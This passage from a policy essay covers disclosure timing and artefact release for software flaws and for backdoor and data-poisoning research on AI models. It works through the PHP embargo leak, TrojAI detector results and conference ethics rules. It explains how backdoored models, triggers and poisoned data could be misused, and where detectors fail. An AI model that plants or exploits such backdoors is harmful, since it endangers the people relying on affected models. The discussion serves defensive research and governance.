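| Publishes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting | 7 days | 7 days | Does not apply |

The maintainer in the example finishes the patch ten days before the deadline and would normally announce the flaw when releasing it. Anthropic then holds back the full details until 23 February, which gives users time to install the patch. If there were no patch on 3 February, Anthropic would normally publish anyway. Under the old rules, the maintainer would have had until 4 April.

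Anthropic gives two reasons for the change. AI models can help write fixes, so maintainers should need less time. Also, if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and Anthropic says it is already seeing this happen more often.

Rediscovery matters, as a hypothetical example shows. If there is a 10% chance in any 30-day period that somebody else finds a flaw, about 73% of flaws will still be private after 90 days. If the chance is 50%, only about 13% will be, so when a maintainer takes the full 90 days to fix a flaw, somebody else will usually have found it first.

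However, a shorter deadline does not slow rediscovery. It helps only if it makes maintainers work faster or if users can protect themselves once they know about the flaw. If a patch will take 70 days regardless of the deadline, publishing on day 30 gives every attacker 40 days to use the flaw before it is fixed. Without publication, only attackers who had found the flaw themselves could use it during that time.

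Anthropic partly allows for this. It will agree on a timetable with the vendor if a flaw is in software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, or if fixing it requires changing a technical standard.

### The burden on maintainers

Anthropic acknowledges that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers, many of whom already have too many reports to read. PHP's security team is a small group of volunteers and contractors. Between July and mid-October 2026, it published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The foundation, which pays some of the developers, attributes the growing number of reports to AI-assisted research.

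To reduce the burden on maintainers, Anthropic says it will include guidance with each report, and a patch or workaround where possible. It will also agree on a pace with them before sending a project many reports. The new deadlines do not cover AI findings that no person has reviewed, and Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to those.

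Anthropic had not always enforced its old deadline. In November 2026, it had still not published serious flaws that it had reported to maintainers more than 90 days earlier, and it gave those maintainers another 30 days. Maintainers who expect such extensions have less reason to hurry, so the new policy's effect will depend on whether Anthropic keeps to it.

In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, written for the open-source software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues that disclosure still needs a process driven by people and trust, however fast AI finds flaws and builds exploits. The handling of a serious memory flaw in PHP supports this. A developer noticed the first signs of the flaw in 2024. The security team found several possible fixes, but each risked breaking existing programs, giving attackers a new way to crash servers, or forcing changes on many third-party extensions.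 The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so work stalled and restarted for months. Writing the code faster would not have helped them decide which drawback to accept.

The same delay is an argument for deadlines. The team knew of no practical attack in 2024 and had more urgent problems, so it could reasonably give the flaw a low priority for a while. But it had no outside deadline for making a decision, and the flaw remained for about two years.

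### The PHP embargo of October 2026

On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported a way to exploit the memory flaw and run code on a web server without logging in. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault on the same day, and Wiz reported more attack methods on 24 August. The PHP team made the repair its top priority and eventually worked through weekends. It planned to release the patches, which also fixed a related flaw, on Thursday 22 October.

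That date was 72 days after Calif's report, within a 90-day deadline but six weeks past a 30-day one. Anthropic's exception might not have applied, because the main difficulty was choosing and building a fix, not installing it on hard-to-update systems. Publication in September would have exposed a large share of the world's websites while the people responsible for the fix were already working as fast as they could.

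By October, close to 100 vendors were working to the embargo, according to Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member whose account appears in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026). Government agencies had also received notice. If each of 100 organisations independently had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. With ten organisations, it would be about 10%.

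News of the flaws leaked on 20 October, two days before the planned release. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, describes several leaks that day. Someone posted anonymously on the forum Hacker News, and screenshots had spread to other sites by the time the post came down. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake, which sped up other people's attempts to build a working attack.

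At least one of the leaks seems to have been innocent. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reported that the user had not known about any restrictions. An embargo binds only those who agreed to it, and anyone who hears about the flaw second-hand may not know about the embargo.

PHP brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. It could not release the patches at once because distributors, who package PHP for users, were still preparing them. One distributor, Chainguard, published its fixed version more than six hours early. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that the flaw was easy to find, that much about it was already public and that other companies had confirmed attacks. Adermann replied that those companies had seen only probing and attempts to exploit the flaw, none confirmed to have succeeded.

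Barnes thought Chainguard was wrong because somebody is always probing, and embargoes could never last if probing were enough to end them. The early release also let attackers study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it. These drawbacks seem to outweigh a six-hour gain.

Lorenc's point that the flaw was easy to find is harder to dismiss. On 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard found the same flaw using its own tools and an AI model, with a basic prompt asking for serious vulnerabilities in PHP. The hint told Chainguard where to look, so the rediscovery was not fully independent, but it suggests that an attacker could have found the flaw with little more than a similar hint.

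### What attackers did

Some attempts came before the patches. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded one four days earlier. That was three days before the public leak, so if Amazon identified it correctly, the attacker had either found the flaw independently or heard about it from someone who knew. The security firm OffSeq runs decoy servers that record attacks. Its *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) dates the first suspicious request to 21:57 UTC on 20 October, about seven hours after the flaws' CVE numbers began circulating. The decoys could not be compromised, so OffSeq's records show only attempts.

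The PHP team had found no working exploit in circulation when it released the patches. Arghire reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) that attacks became widespread soon afterwards. The embargo still mostly worked, because it kept the flaw out of public view for ten weeks and defenders lost only about a day to the leak.

Releasing a patch did not protect everyone, however. Greig reported an estimate from the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive one. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP released fixes for seven more critical flaws in November, including one that an October patch had not fully fixed. The leak is unlikely to explain the incomplete patch, since it moved the release by only a day, but the incomplete patch is a reason to test repairs carefully even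 when a deadline is close.

### OpenAI's five stages

The plan that OpenAI drew from the PHP response is meant for critical flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare get early notice. A hosting company might test a temporary protection, for example.
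3. The responders inform governments. In the PHP case, these included the White House and CISA.
4. Once the fix and the disclosure plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

Early notice depends on whether an organisation can protect others, how long it needs and whether it can handle sensitive information. Each recipient gets only the detail its job requires. The group would reconsider the timetable if attackers used the flaw, news of it leaked, a public code change revealed it, or slow repairs left users at greater risk.

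The plan sets the order of its stages but no dates. OpenAI is still asking maintainers and others how long the period before disclosure should be, and how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of a leak. The PHP case suggests keeping the fourth stage short, because that is when the most people know and the patch is nearly ready. Distributors still need enough time to have their packages ready if the news leaks.

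### When there is no patch to wait for

Anthropic's deadlines and OpenAI's plan are designed for flaws that somebody can patch. Developers can patch a backdoor in one named model by retraining or replacing the model. A general poisoning technique has no patch, so researchers who waited until 30 days after a patch to publish full details would never publish them.

They could instead count from some other protective step. The main candidates differ in who can complete them and whom they protect.

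| Step | Who completes it | Who benefits | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published detector | The researchers or another team | Anyone able to run it | Models whose backdoors it misses |
| Cleaned dataset | The dataset maintainer | Developers who train on the new version | Existing models and old copies of the data |
| Retrained model | The model's developer | Users who install the new version | Adapted copies and every other model |

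A detector could protect users of many models, but nobody can say when a good one will be ready. It also has to be accurate enough for people to act on its results. If 10 out of 1,000 models have a backdoor, a detector that catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the clean ones will raise about 59 alarms, of which 50 are false. Attackers could also use a published detector to refine their backdoors, as with the fake-news detector for Grover.

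A cleaned dataset makes a better milestone, because one maintainer can finish the work and outsiders can check that it has been released. If the attack technique is new, there may be no poisoned entries to remove yet. The maintainer can still block the route an attacker would use, as several image-dataset maintainers did by publishing fingerprints of the original files.

Retraining comes closest to an ordinary patch. The researchers can test their trigger on the retrained model to check that it no longer has any effect. But the developer must clean the training data first, and the process can take much longer if the model is inside a medical device.

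Publishing a technique should not depend on any of these steps, since each could take years or never happen. It makes more sense to ask the organisations that can act how long they need, then set a final date that applies even if they haven't finished. CERT/CC's 45-day period is a reasonable starting point because it applies whether or not a patch exists.

For example, a team might report a new way to poison a public X-ray dataset on 4 January 2027. The maintainer needs until 1 February to tighten its checks on contributors, and a developer that trains on the data wants until April to retrain its model. The team could set 18 February, 45 days after the report, as its final publication date. By then the maintainer should have finished, and the developer could have warned its customers, even though its new model would not be ready. A longer wait would be justified if the developer's model were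 already in clinical use and the paper would make the model much easier to attack. There is no reason for an embargo if nobody can take a useful step before publication.

The team also needs a plan for a leak. When news of a PHP flaw leaked, PHP was able to release its patch a day early, but researchers with a new poisoning technique would have only advice to offer. Daubois wrote that the rumours about the PHP flaw were right about its severity but wrong about most of the details people needed to respond. A setting widely shared as a temporary fix was not the real one. Researchers can reduce such confusion by writing a public warning, including any temporary protections, before they send the first private report.

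## Choosing which details, code and models to release

Researchers also have to decide what to publish, not only when. They can announce a backdoor attack without explaining how it works, or publish the code but withhold the poisoned model. They can also release some parts later than others, or only to certain people.

### Eight separate choices

| Part of the work | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains | Usual middle course |
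|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the attack | A reason to check data and suppliers | A reason to try it | A general description |
| Measured effect | A basis for setting priorities | A sign of whether it is worth the effort | Overall results, without naming targets |
| Method | An understanding of which step to block | The idea behind the attack | Early notice to those who can block it, then publication |
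| Code | A way to check the results and test defences | A working tool that takes less skill | Code on request, or delayed release |
| Trigger | A way to test for that backdoor | Control of any copy still in use | Private reports until owners replace the model |
| Poisoned data | Examples for testing filters | Ready-made poison | Credentialed access |
| Poisoned model | Something to test detectors on | A file to pass off as clean | Credentialed access |
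| Defence | Protection | A chance to practise getting past it | Release before the attack, or with it |

Restricting access to a backdoored model does little if everything needed to rebuild it is public. Anyone with the code can usually make the poisoned data, and anyone with the data can usually train the model.

*What the Model Cannot See* (2026), a paper on backdoors in language models, released its method, its detectors and the programs that generate the training data, but each request for the backdoored models needs individual approval. The paper argues that the attack is easy to reproduce, while a working detector depends on details that are easier to miss. That is a good reason to publish the detectors, but restricting the models only stops people who can't train their own.

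Publishing only the measured effect is often safer. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), a study of software flaws that were not yet public, released anonymised outcomes and an analysis that others can rerun, but withheld the targets and the instructions for exploiting them. Readers can check the totals but not whether any particular attack worked.

Publishing the trigger for a backdoored model helps others repeat the experiment, and it harms nobody if the only copy of the model is in the laboratory. If other people are running the model, the trigger should appear only in the private reports.

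### How credentialed access works

Credentialed access means that someone checks who an applicant is before handing over the files. PhysioNet, which hosts medical research data, uses it for some datasets, including MIMIC, a collection of hospital records. According to PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?*, applicants describe themselves and their research, and staff check that they have a legitimate interest in the data. Applicants may also have to complete a training course. They then sign an agreement to use the data only for lawful scientific research and not to share it. Each person needs their own approval, so a lecturer can't pass the data on to a class.

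Approval typically takes one to two weeks. In April 2022, after a surge in applications, PhysioNet (2022) warned of delays of up to 45 days. A university group that offered a poisoned model on the same terms would have to review applications itself, perhaps for years. PhysioNet's checks are mainly meant to protect patients' privacy, so the group would also have to ask more about what applicants want to test and where they will keep the file.

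PhysioNet's agreement also affects teams that use its restricted data in their own attacks. Anyone who openly publishes results must contribute the code behind them to a repository open to the research community. A team that poisons a private copy of MIMIC could therefore break the agreement if it publishes the paper but withholds its attack code. A repository with credentialed access might satisfy the rule, but the team should ask PhysioNet before starting. The team also can't print a patient's scan to show what the trigger looks like without that patient's explicit consent. PhysioNet recommends using synthetic data instead.

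### The case for full release

The main argument for releasing everything is that testing a defence requires attacks. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives this reason for including its attack test cases among the files it promises to release, and judges that they would do more to improve security than to help attackers.

Independent checks also need code. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce machine-learning papers and found that they succeeded far less often when no code was available. It also cites a human researcher who had earlier tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with only 162.

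A partial release can let readers check a paper's statistics but not the underlying evidence. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a defence against people who strip the safety training out of open models. It includes the scores, so anyone can recompute the statistics, but withholds the models and the text behind those scores. It acknowledges that outsiders can't repeat the training runs from the public code alone.

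Withholding code probably hinders people checking a backdoor paper more than it hinders attackers, because a checker may need to reproduce the paper's exact figures, while an attacker only needs a backdoor that works. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), two AI agents tried to reproduce a table from a 2014 social-science study. Without the original code, one agent matched at most 1% of the exact figures and the other at most 40%; with the code, both matched essentially all of them. But the agents could reliably recover the study's main conclusions from the methods section alone.

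### TrojAI's library of backdoored models

TrojAI, the IARPA programme that built poisoned models for detector research, is the largest test of open release. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran much of the testing and hosted a public leaderboard open to outside teams. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's datasets contain 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and another 28,235 models were left over. The datasets cover image recognition, language, game-playing and cybersecurity.

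This variety was useful because detectors easily overfit, learning the peculiarities of the models they were trained on. Many were very sensitive to details such as how long a model had been trained, and methods that worked on images often failed on text. If each team had tested its detector only on its own backdoors, it might never have noticed these problems. Combining detectors from several teams also worked better than combining those of any single team.

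The programme settled on two main ways to find a backdoor. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models. Trigger inversion reconstructs the trigger from the model's behaviour. It takes much more computing but was arguably more successful.

Both kinds of detector had trouble with clean models that had learned misleading shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans" because attackers can sometimes exploit them like planted triggers. They also conclude that completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model is an unsolved problem.

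The researchers also ran existing detectors on leftover models with lower attack success rates. Official rounds used backdoors that worked nearly every time or at least fairly reliably, but an attacker who gets many attempts may be satisfied with a weaker one. They scored each detector on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of clean and backdoored models and 0.5 means guessing. For models that answer questions about a text, the median score fell by less than 0.05. For large language models, the four best detectors had all scored 1 in the official round, but the worst result on the weaker backdoors was close to guessing. The large language model test used only 12 low-success models, so it is better evidence that a perfect score can mislead than of how often detectors fail.

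Large language models are also the library's smallest category, with 194 of the 19,264 models. The largest of these had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems.

Releasing the TrojAI models openly carried little risk because the programme built them for testing, and many early rounds used simple attacks. Releasing a poisoned copy of a model that hospitals already use would be much more dangerous.

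For each round of TrojAI, NIST published a training set but initially kept the test models on its own machines. Teams sent in their detectors, which NIST ran without an internet connection. This was meant to keep the tests fair by preventing anyone from examining the models by hand. A team with a model too dangerous to share could use the same arrangement to let other researchers test detectors on it without giving them the file. The drawback is the engineering work of running other people's detectors, since research code often fails when its author isn't there to supervise it.

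### The H5N1 dispute

The best-known attempt to publish a result while withholding the details involved bird flu. In late 2011, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review two unpublished papers. The papers described how teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human influenza.

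NSABB advised the journals to publish the conclusions without the data that would let someone repeat the experiments, the first time it had made such a recommendation. According to its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the journals' editors agreed to consider this only if there was a way to give the full details to the influenza researchers and health officials who needed them.

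The government looked for a secure way to do this but had not found one by the time the board met again in March 2012. Many of the obstacles were legal. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre that also publishes news, reported that a World Health Organization meeting that February had opposed the redacted papers, mainly because arranging access quickly would be too difficult. Access also had to be international, because people in countries where the virus was circulating might use the findings to watch for dangerous mutations. The findings would have been hard to keep secure with many recipients, but the board worried that limiting access to a few could make the United States look as if it were keeping health information to itself.

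In March, the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some revision. The majority thought the papers would not enable misuse in the near term, partly because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the findings could help surveillance. The minority believed that Fouchier's data could be misused immediately and doubted that health officials could benefit from it soon. Both papers appeared in full, one in May and the other in June.

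New information about the risk therefore did much to change the board's mind. But there was also no way to share the details selectively, so redaction would have kept them from health officials as well as attackers. The board still wanted the government to create a way to do so. Michael Osterholm, who dissented, complained that the recommendations "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript", according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*.

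In November 2012, the board listed four features that might justify restricting an H5N1 paper:

- the research produces a virus that could do substantial harm;
- the harm could happen soon;
- countermeasures are missing or inadequate;
- misuse would take little extra information and only readily available skills and materials.

A paper did not need to meet all four, and a sufficiently severe danger could outweigh the rest. The list applies fairly well to backdoors. A new way to poison X-ray classifiers may be easy to copy and have no good countermeasure, but it harms nobody until an attacker gets poisoned data or a poisoned model into use. The case for keeping it secret is therefore weaker than for a virus that spreads by itself. The case is much stronger for withholding a finished, poisoned copy of a classifier that hospitals already use, together with its trigger.

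### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The government had issued its own warnings three days earlier. The companies withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries.

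The public advice was to move quickly to the post-quantum standards, a newer set of encryption methods based on different mathematics. But outsiders could not tell which of their systems were at risk, or check the companies' statement that they had reported the weaknesses promptly.

The official warnings left it unclear how serious the problem was. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the National Security Agency, in a notice it issued by itself, called the discoveries a significant threat, while a joint notice from three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true, but readers could not tell how from the notices. The only outside confirmation came from people with official access. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity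 agency, which the United States had briefed, considered the discovery new and valid.

Anthropic had been much more open in July than in December, when the public had neither code nor a proof to examine. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) explained that the HAWK attack was very easy to verify, because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see it recover the keys. The AES result was harder to verify, because even with a computer-checked proof, an expert may have to confirm that the theorem proved is the intended one.

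It still made sense to withhold the details in December, because defenders could act without them. Both companies brought their own switch to the new standards forward to the first half of 2027. But without the details, an organisation with hundreds of systems can't tell which to replace first. The details may also not stay secret, since the companies themselves noted that laboratories outside America are doing such research too.

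Backdoor researchers can use this approach if their warning includes a step people can take without knowing the method, such as checking a dataset's digital fingerprints before training a model on it. Without such a step, the warning mostly causes alarm. The researchers can also make their claims easier to trust by privately showing the evidence to an independent expert. If they publish a digital fingerprint of the withheld report, readers can later confirm that nobody has changed it.

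### How partial release fails

Redaction fails if readers can fill in the missing details. An expert may need only the idea, and AI agents increasingly let less skilled people work out the rest. *ReproBAIT* (2026) gave coding agents limited descriptions of three biological AI tools, along with the training resources, and asked them to build the tools. The agents came close to the performance of the released version for one tool and matched or exceeded the published result for another, but no attempt clearly succeeded on the third. Giving the agents the full paper instead of only the abstract helped modestly with one tool and did not consistently help with the others. The agents may have remembered some of the material from their own training, but an attacker could benefit from that too.

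Claude also reproduced all of Clarke and colleagues' poisoning results from written descriptions, so the problem isn't limited to biological tools. Before publishing a redacted paper, a team can give it to a coding agent and see whether the agent rebuilds the attack. If it does, the redaction mainly inconveniences readers, and the team has to choose between withholding the whole method and publishing it in full. The team should run the test on its own machines, with an open model if possible, so that the draft doesn't leak.

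Restricted access fails when nobody examines the requests. On Hugging Face, a dataset's owner can require people to request access, but Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* explains that the site approves every request automatically unless the owner changes the setting. Anyone willing to share a username and email address gets the files immediately. The owner can block a user later, but that doesn't delete what the user has already downloaded.

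How well manual approval prevents misuse depends on what the reviewers check. *CIPHER* (2026), a framework for reproducing attacks on image generators, promises to remove dangerous parts of its high-risk code or restrict that code to verified academic researchers. A university email address can show that someone is an academic, but not what they plan to do with the code. A team that offers files on request should decide in advance who will read the requests, what counts as a good reason, and who will take over when the student who wrote the code leaves.

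Delayed release fails if the material is never released. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) withholds its full attack suites until the final version of the paper is public, and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* promises its files after acceptance. Both plans are reasonable, but they depend on busy authors remembering to upload the material when they already have their publication. Lent and colleagues' survey showed that links to code are often missing or broken.

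Authors can avoid this by depositing the files before the paper appears and setting a release date. PhysioNet allows such embargoes in some circumstances. The project's page is visible from the start, but nobody can download the data until the embargo ends.

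## What conferences and journals require

Academic careers depend on publication, so conferences and journals can influence how researchers behave. For example, authors are more likely to release the files they have promised if a conference will not publish the paper without them. The leading security conferences also use this influence to shape how researchers handle ethics and disclosure. They can require an ethics statement, send a doubtful paper to an ethics committee, set rules for sharing artefacts, delay publication under an embargo, or reject the paper.

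Ethics committees usually only advise. Hantke and colleagues describe a process in which a reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members examine it and question its authors, and the committee makes a recommendation to the conference's chairs, who decide. A paper that no reviewer flags never reaches the committee, and reviewers who concentrate on the technical work may miss an ethical problem. One researcher Hantke and colleagues interviewed suggested that committees also check a random sample of papers.

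Rejection is the strongest penalty, but it cannot undo harm from the experiment. It also cannot keep an attack secret, because researchers can post the paper online or submit it elsewhere. An interviewee had seen one leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it.

### Three years of changes at USENIX Security

USENIX Security's call for papers first mentioned research ethics in 2013, in a single sentence. For the 2025 conference, USENIX required every paper to include a section on ethics and gave authors an extra page for ethics and open science. Authors also had to attest that they had considered the ethics of the research and that their plans for after publication were ethical.

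Many authors were unprepared for the change. According to Hantke and colleagues, more than 20% of submissions in the first of the year's two cycles were rejected, mainly for missing ethics sections. The chairs' own count, in slides from CSET (a workshop on cybersecurity experiments, not the Georgetown centre with the same initials), shows that they rejected 350 of that year's 2,385 submissions for breaking submission rules, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. If the 245 made up more than 20% of the first cycle, the rate in the second was about 9% or lower. Authors evidently learned to include the section, but it's unclear from these figures whether they thought harder about ethics.

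For 2026, USENIX required an ethics statement with a stakeholder analysis, in which authors had to report any harms they had not prevented and explain why they had decided to do the research and publish it. They could use another method of analysis if they justified it. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the statement was inadequate or had the wrong heading.

The ethics appendix is "no longer mandatory" for 2027 but is strongly encouraged, according to USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026). USENIX expects most papers to use established methods and need little ethical analysis, which should let authors and reviewers concentrate on new or substantial risks. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every paper, and the conference can reject one on ethical grounds.

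The open science appendix is still required. A team that submits a backdoor paper in January 2027 and withholds its poisoned model must therefore explain why, but it does not have to explain why it built the model unless the reviewers ask.

### Artefacts and embargoes in 2027

USENIX wants authors to share everything readers need to evaluate a paper's main results, including code, data and models. The conference accepts a paper only on condition that its authors publish whichever of these artefacts they can, and a committee checks that the final link works.

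USENIX lets authors keep an artefact private for reasons that include licensing, harm to the people studied and "adversarial risk" (attackers could use it), but asks them to show it to reviewers in confidence if possible. The 2026 version of this exception covered attack methods that people might misuse before defences were in place, which implied that authors would withhold them only temporarily. The 2027 wording suits backdoor techniques better because a defence may never be found.

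Reviewers normally get the files through an anonymous link, which is a poor way to share a poisoned copy of a model that hospitals use because anyone who obtains the link may be able to open it. ACM CCS, another leading security conference, encourages authors in its *Call for Papers* to provide partial, synthetic or redacted artefacts if they can't share everything. For example, a team could give reviewers a small model with the same kind of backdoor, trained on synthetic scans.

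USENIX also lets authors request an embargo on an accepted paper until the conference opens on 11 August 2027. This mainly helps first-cycle authors, whose papers would otherwise appear online soon after the final versions are due on 14 January. Second-cycle papers come out on the opening day anyway.

Many teams will not need the extra time that an embargo provides. If a team told a vendor about a flaw on the first submission deadline, 25 August 2026, the vendor would have 142 days before final papers were due, well over the usual 90. An embargo would extend this to 351 days. But it applies only to the conference's copy, so the team would also have to keep the flaw out of preprints and talks, both of which USENIX allows during review.

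### How other venues compare

The other leading security conferences differ most in when they expect authors to warn those affected. IEEE S&P, which has the clearest deadline, strongly recommends disclosure before submission and requires it by the time rebuttals (authors' replies to reviewers) are due. The chairs allow more time only in exceptional cases. Papers that present new attacks must also discuss how people could use them for harm.

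The NDSS Symposium, which covers network and system security, expects authors who report a potentially high-impact vulnerability to say how they disclosed it or at least discuss their plan for disclosing it. It leaves the ethics section optional.

In its 2025 checklist, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asked authors whether they had discussed their work's wider effects and what safeguards they had put in place before releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. The checklist had no question about warning the owners of vulnerable systems.

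Biomedical journals focus on protecting study participants, such as volunteers whose brain signals researchers record. *IEEE Transactions on Neural Systems and Rehabilitation Engineering*, which published a backdoor attack on EEG-based brain-computer interfaces in 2023, follows IEEE's rule that authors state whether a review board approved their research on people. A team that tests an attack on a public EEG dataset can comply without telling any device maker.

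| Venue | Ethics statement | Telling affected parties |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Strongly encouraged | Refers authors to the 2026 guidelines, which expect disclosure as soon as they find a flaw |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | Required, though "None" is an acceptable answer | Required by the rebuttal deadline |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Required if the paper raises ethical concerns | Follows USENIX's 2026 policy |
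| NDSS Symposium 2027 | Optional | A report or a plan for high-impact flaws |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Checklist | Not among the questions |
| *IEEE Transactions on Neural Systems and Rehabilitation Engineering* | Statement on review-board approval for research on people | Not part of that statement |

The security conferences wrote their disclosure rules mainly for flaws in particular systems. IEEE S&P's rule, for example, covers vulnerabilities in "deployed systems". A team that has backdoored only its own models could argue that it has nothing to disclose, even if the technique would work on models other people use. The rule on new attacks still applies, so reviewers can ask whether anyone would benefit from an early warning.

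Smaller conferences sometimes copy these policies, so a gap in one leading conference's policy can spread to others. The *Call for Papers* for ACNS 2026, a conference on applied cryptography and network security, adapts the IEEE S&P text on disclosure.

### What researchers want ethics rules to achieve

Hantke and colleagues examined 99 calls for papers and 37 review forms from the four leading security conferences: USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS. They also interviewed ten senior researchers, most of whom had chaired conferences or ethics committees, and ten junior researchers.

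The interviewees named four broad aims for ethics rules: to protect people outside the field from harm, to build shared standards within it, to guide individual authors and reviewers, and to protect the reputation of conferences and their organisers from legal trouble.

Eighteen of the 20 mentioned some benefit to the research community, such as making authors think about ethics. The other two spoke only of preventing harm and avoiding legal liability, and both thought the conferences had already done enough. This difference explains much of the dispute over compulsory statements. A committee that can recommend rejection may be enough if the only aim is to stop harmful papers, but requiring everyone to write a statement makes more sense if the aim is also to teach researchers to consider ethics.

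The interviews can't show how common either view is. People who agree to an interview about ethics probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and the junior researchers had all published at one of the four conferences.

### Should every paper have an ethics statement?

The best argument for a compulsory statement came from an interviewee who said that the worst ethical problems occur in papers whose authors don't realise that ethics applies to their work. Those authors will leave out an optional section. The Minnesota researchers who sent faulty patches to Linux, for instance, believed they were studying a process rather than people. More than half of the interviewees said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their work. For a low-risk paper, the section need only be a few sentences long.

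Opponents object to the burden on researchers whose work raises few ethical questions. Six interviewees said that some work, such as theoretical cryptography or analysing code on one's own computer, does not need a detailed ethics discussion. One chair said of the USENIX rule that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because the conference rejected papers over the form of their ethics statements.

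Strict enforcement can also lead people to fill in the form without thinking. Two junior researchers admitted copying wording from other papers or having a language model write the section. A senior researcher compared the rule to complicated password requirements, which led people to reuse passwords and made security worse.

Hantke and colleagues recommend a compulsory ethics statement, with clearly defined exceptions. Authors would answer a short checklist about who the work affects and how, what they did to reduce harm, and why they went ahead. Those with nothing to discuss could then certify that they were exempt.

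This seems a good compromise for backdoor research. Researchers set out to make an attack work, so they can hardly claim misuse is irrelevant, and a page of explanation takes little work compared with the experiments. But a language model can produce a polished page in seconds, so good writing is no longer much evidence of careful thought. Reviewers would learn more if conferences asked for facts they can check, such as whom the team told and when. Lent and colleagues found no reports of coordinated disclosure in their survey, so even a one-line answer would be an improvement.

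### A reviewer's checklist for a backdoor paper

The questions below draw largely on USENIX's 2026 guidelines, which remain the most detailed of the conference policies.

| Question | A good answer | Sign of a weak section |
|---|---|---|
| Who could carry out the attack? | The access, skill and data an attacker needs | The attacker controls the training, with no explanation of how |
| Who could it harm? | Named groups, including people who use affected models | Only "users" or "society" |
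| Did the experiment touch other people's systems? | Private copies, or permission and a plan to limit harm | "Earlier papers did the same" |
| Whom did the team tell? | Recipients, dates and any response | A promise of "responsible disclosure" without a plan |
| Where are the poisoned files now? | How the team stores and labels them, and when it will delete them | No mention of them |
| What is the team releasing? | A reason for each artefact it releases or withholds | One sentence that covers everything |
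| What risks remain? | Harms that the team could not prevent | A claim that the proposed defence removes all risk |
| Why publish? | What defenders learn that earlier papers did not tell them | Only that the work "raises awareness" |

Suppose a paper describes a new way to poison a public X-ray dataset, and its whole ethics section reads: "We used de-identified public data, so our review board did not require approval. Our attack follows standard practice. We will release all code and models to support research on defences."

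All three sentences may be true, but they leave out most of what a reviewer needs to know. The first covers the patients in the dataset but not those whose hospital might later use a poisoned model. The second relies on precedent, which USENIX does not accept as enough to show that a study was ethical. The third mentions defenders but not attackers, who could use the same code and models.

The reviewer should ask whether the team has told the dataset's maintainers, and what those maintainers could do before publication. The reviewer could also ask whether the released models are copies of ones that hospitals use. The team can still fix both problems by contacting the maintainers during the rebuttal period and withholding the most dangerous models.

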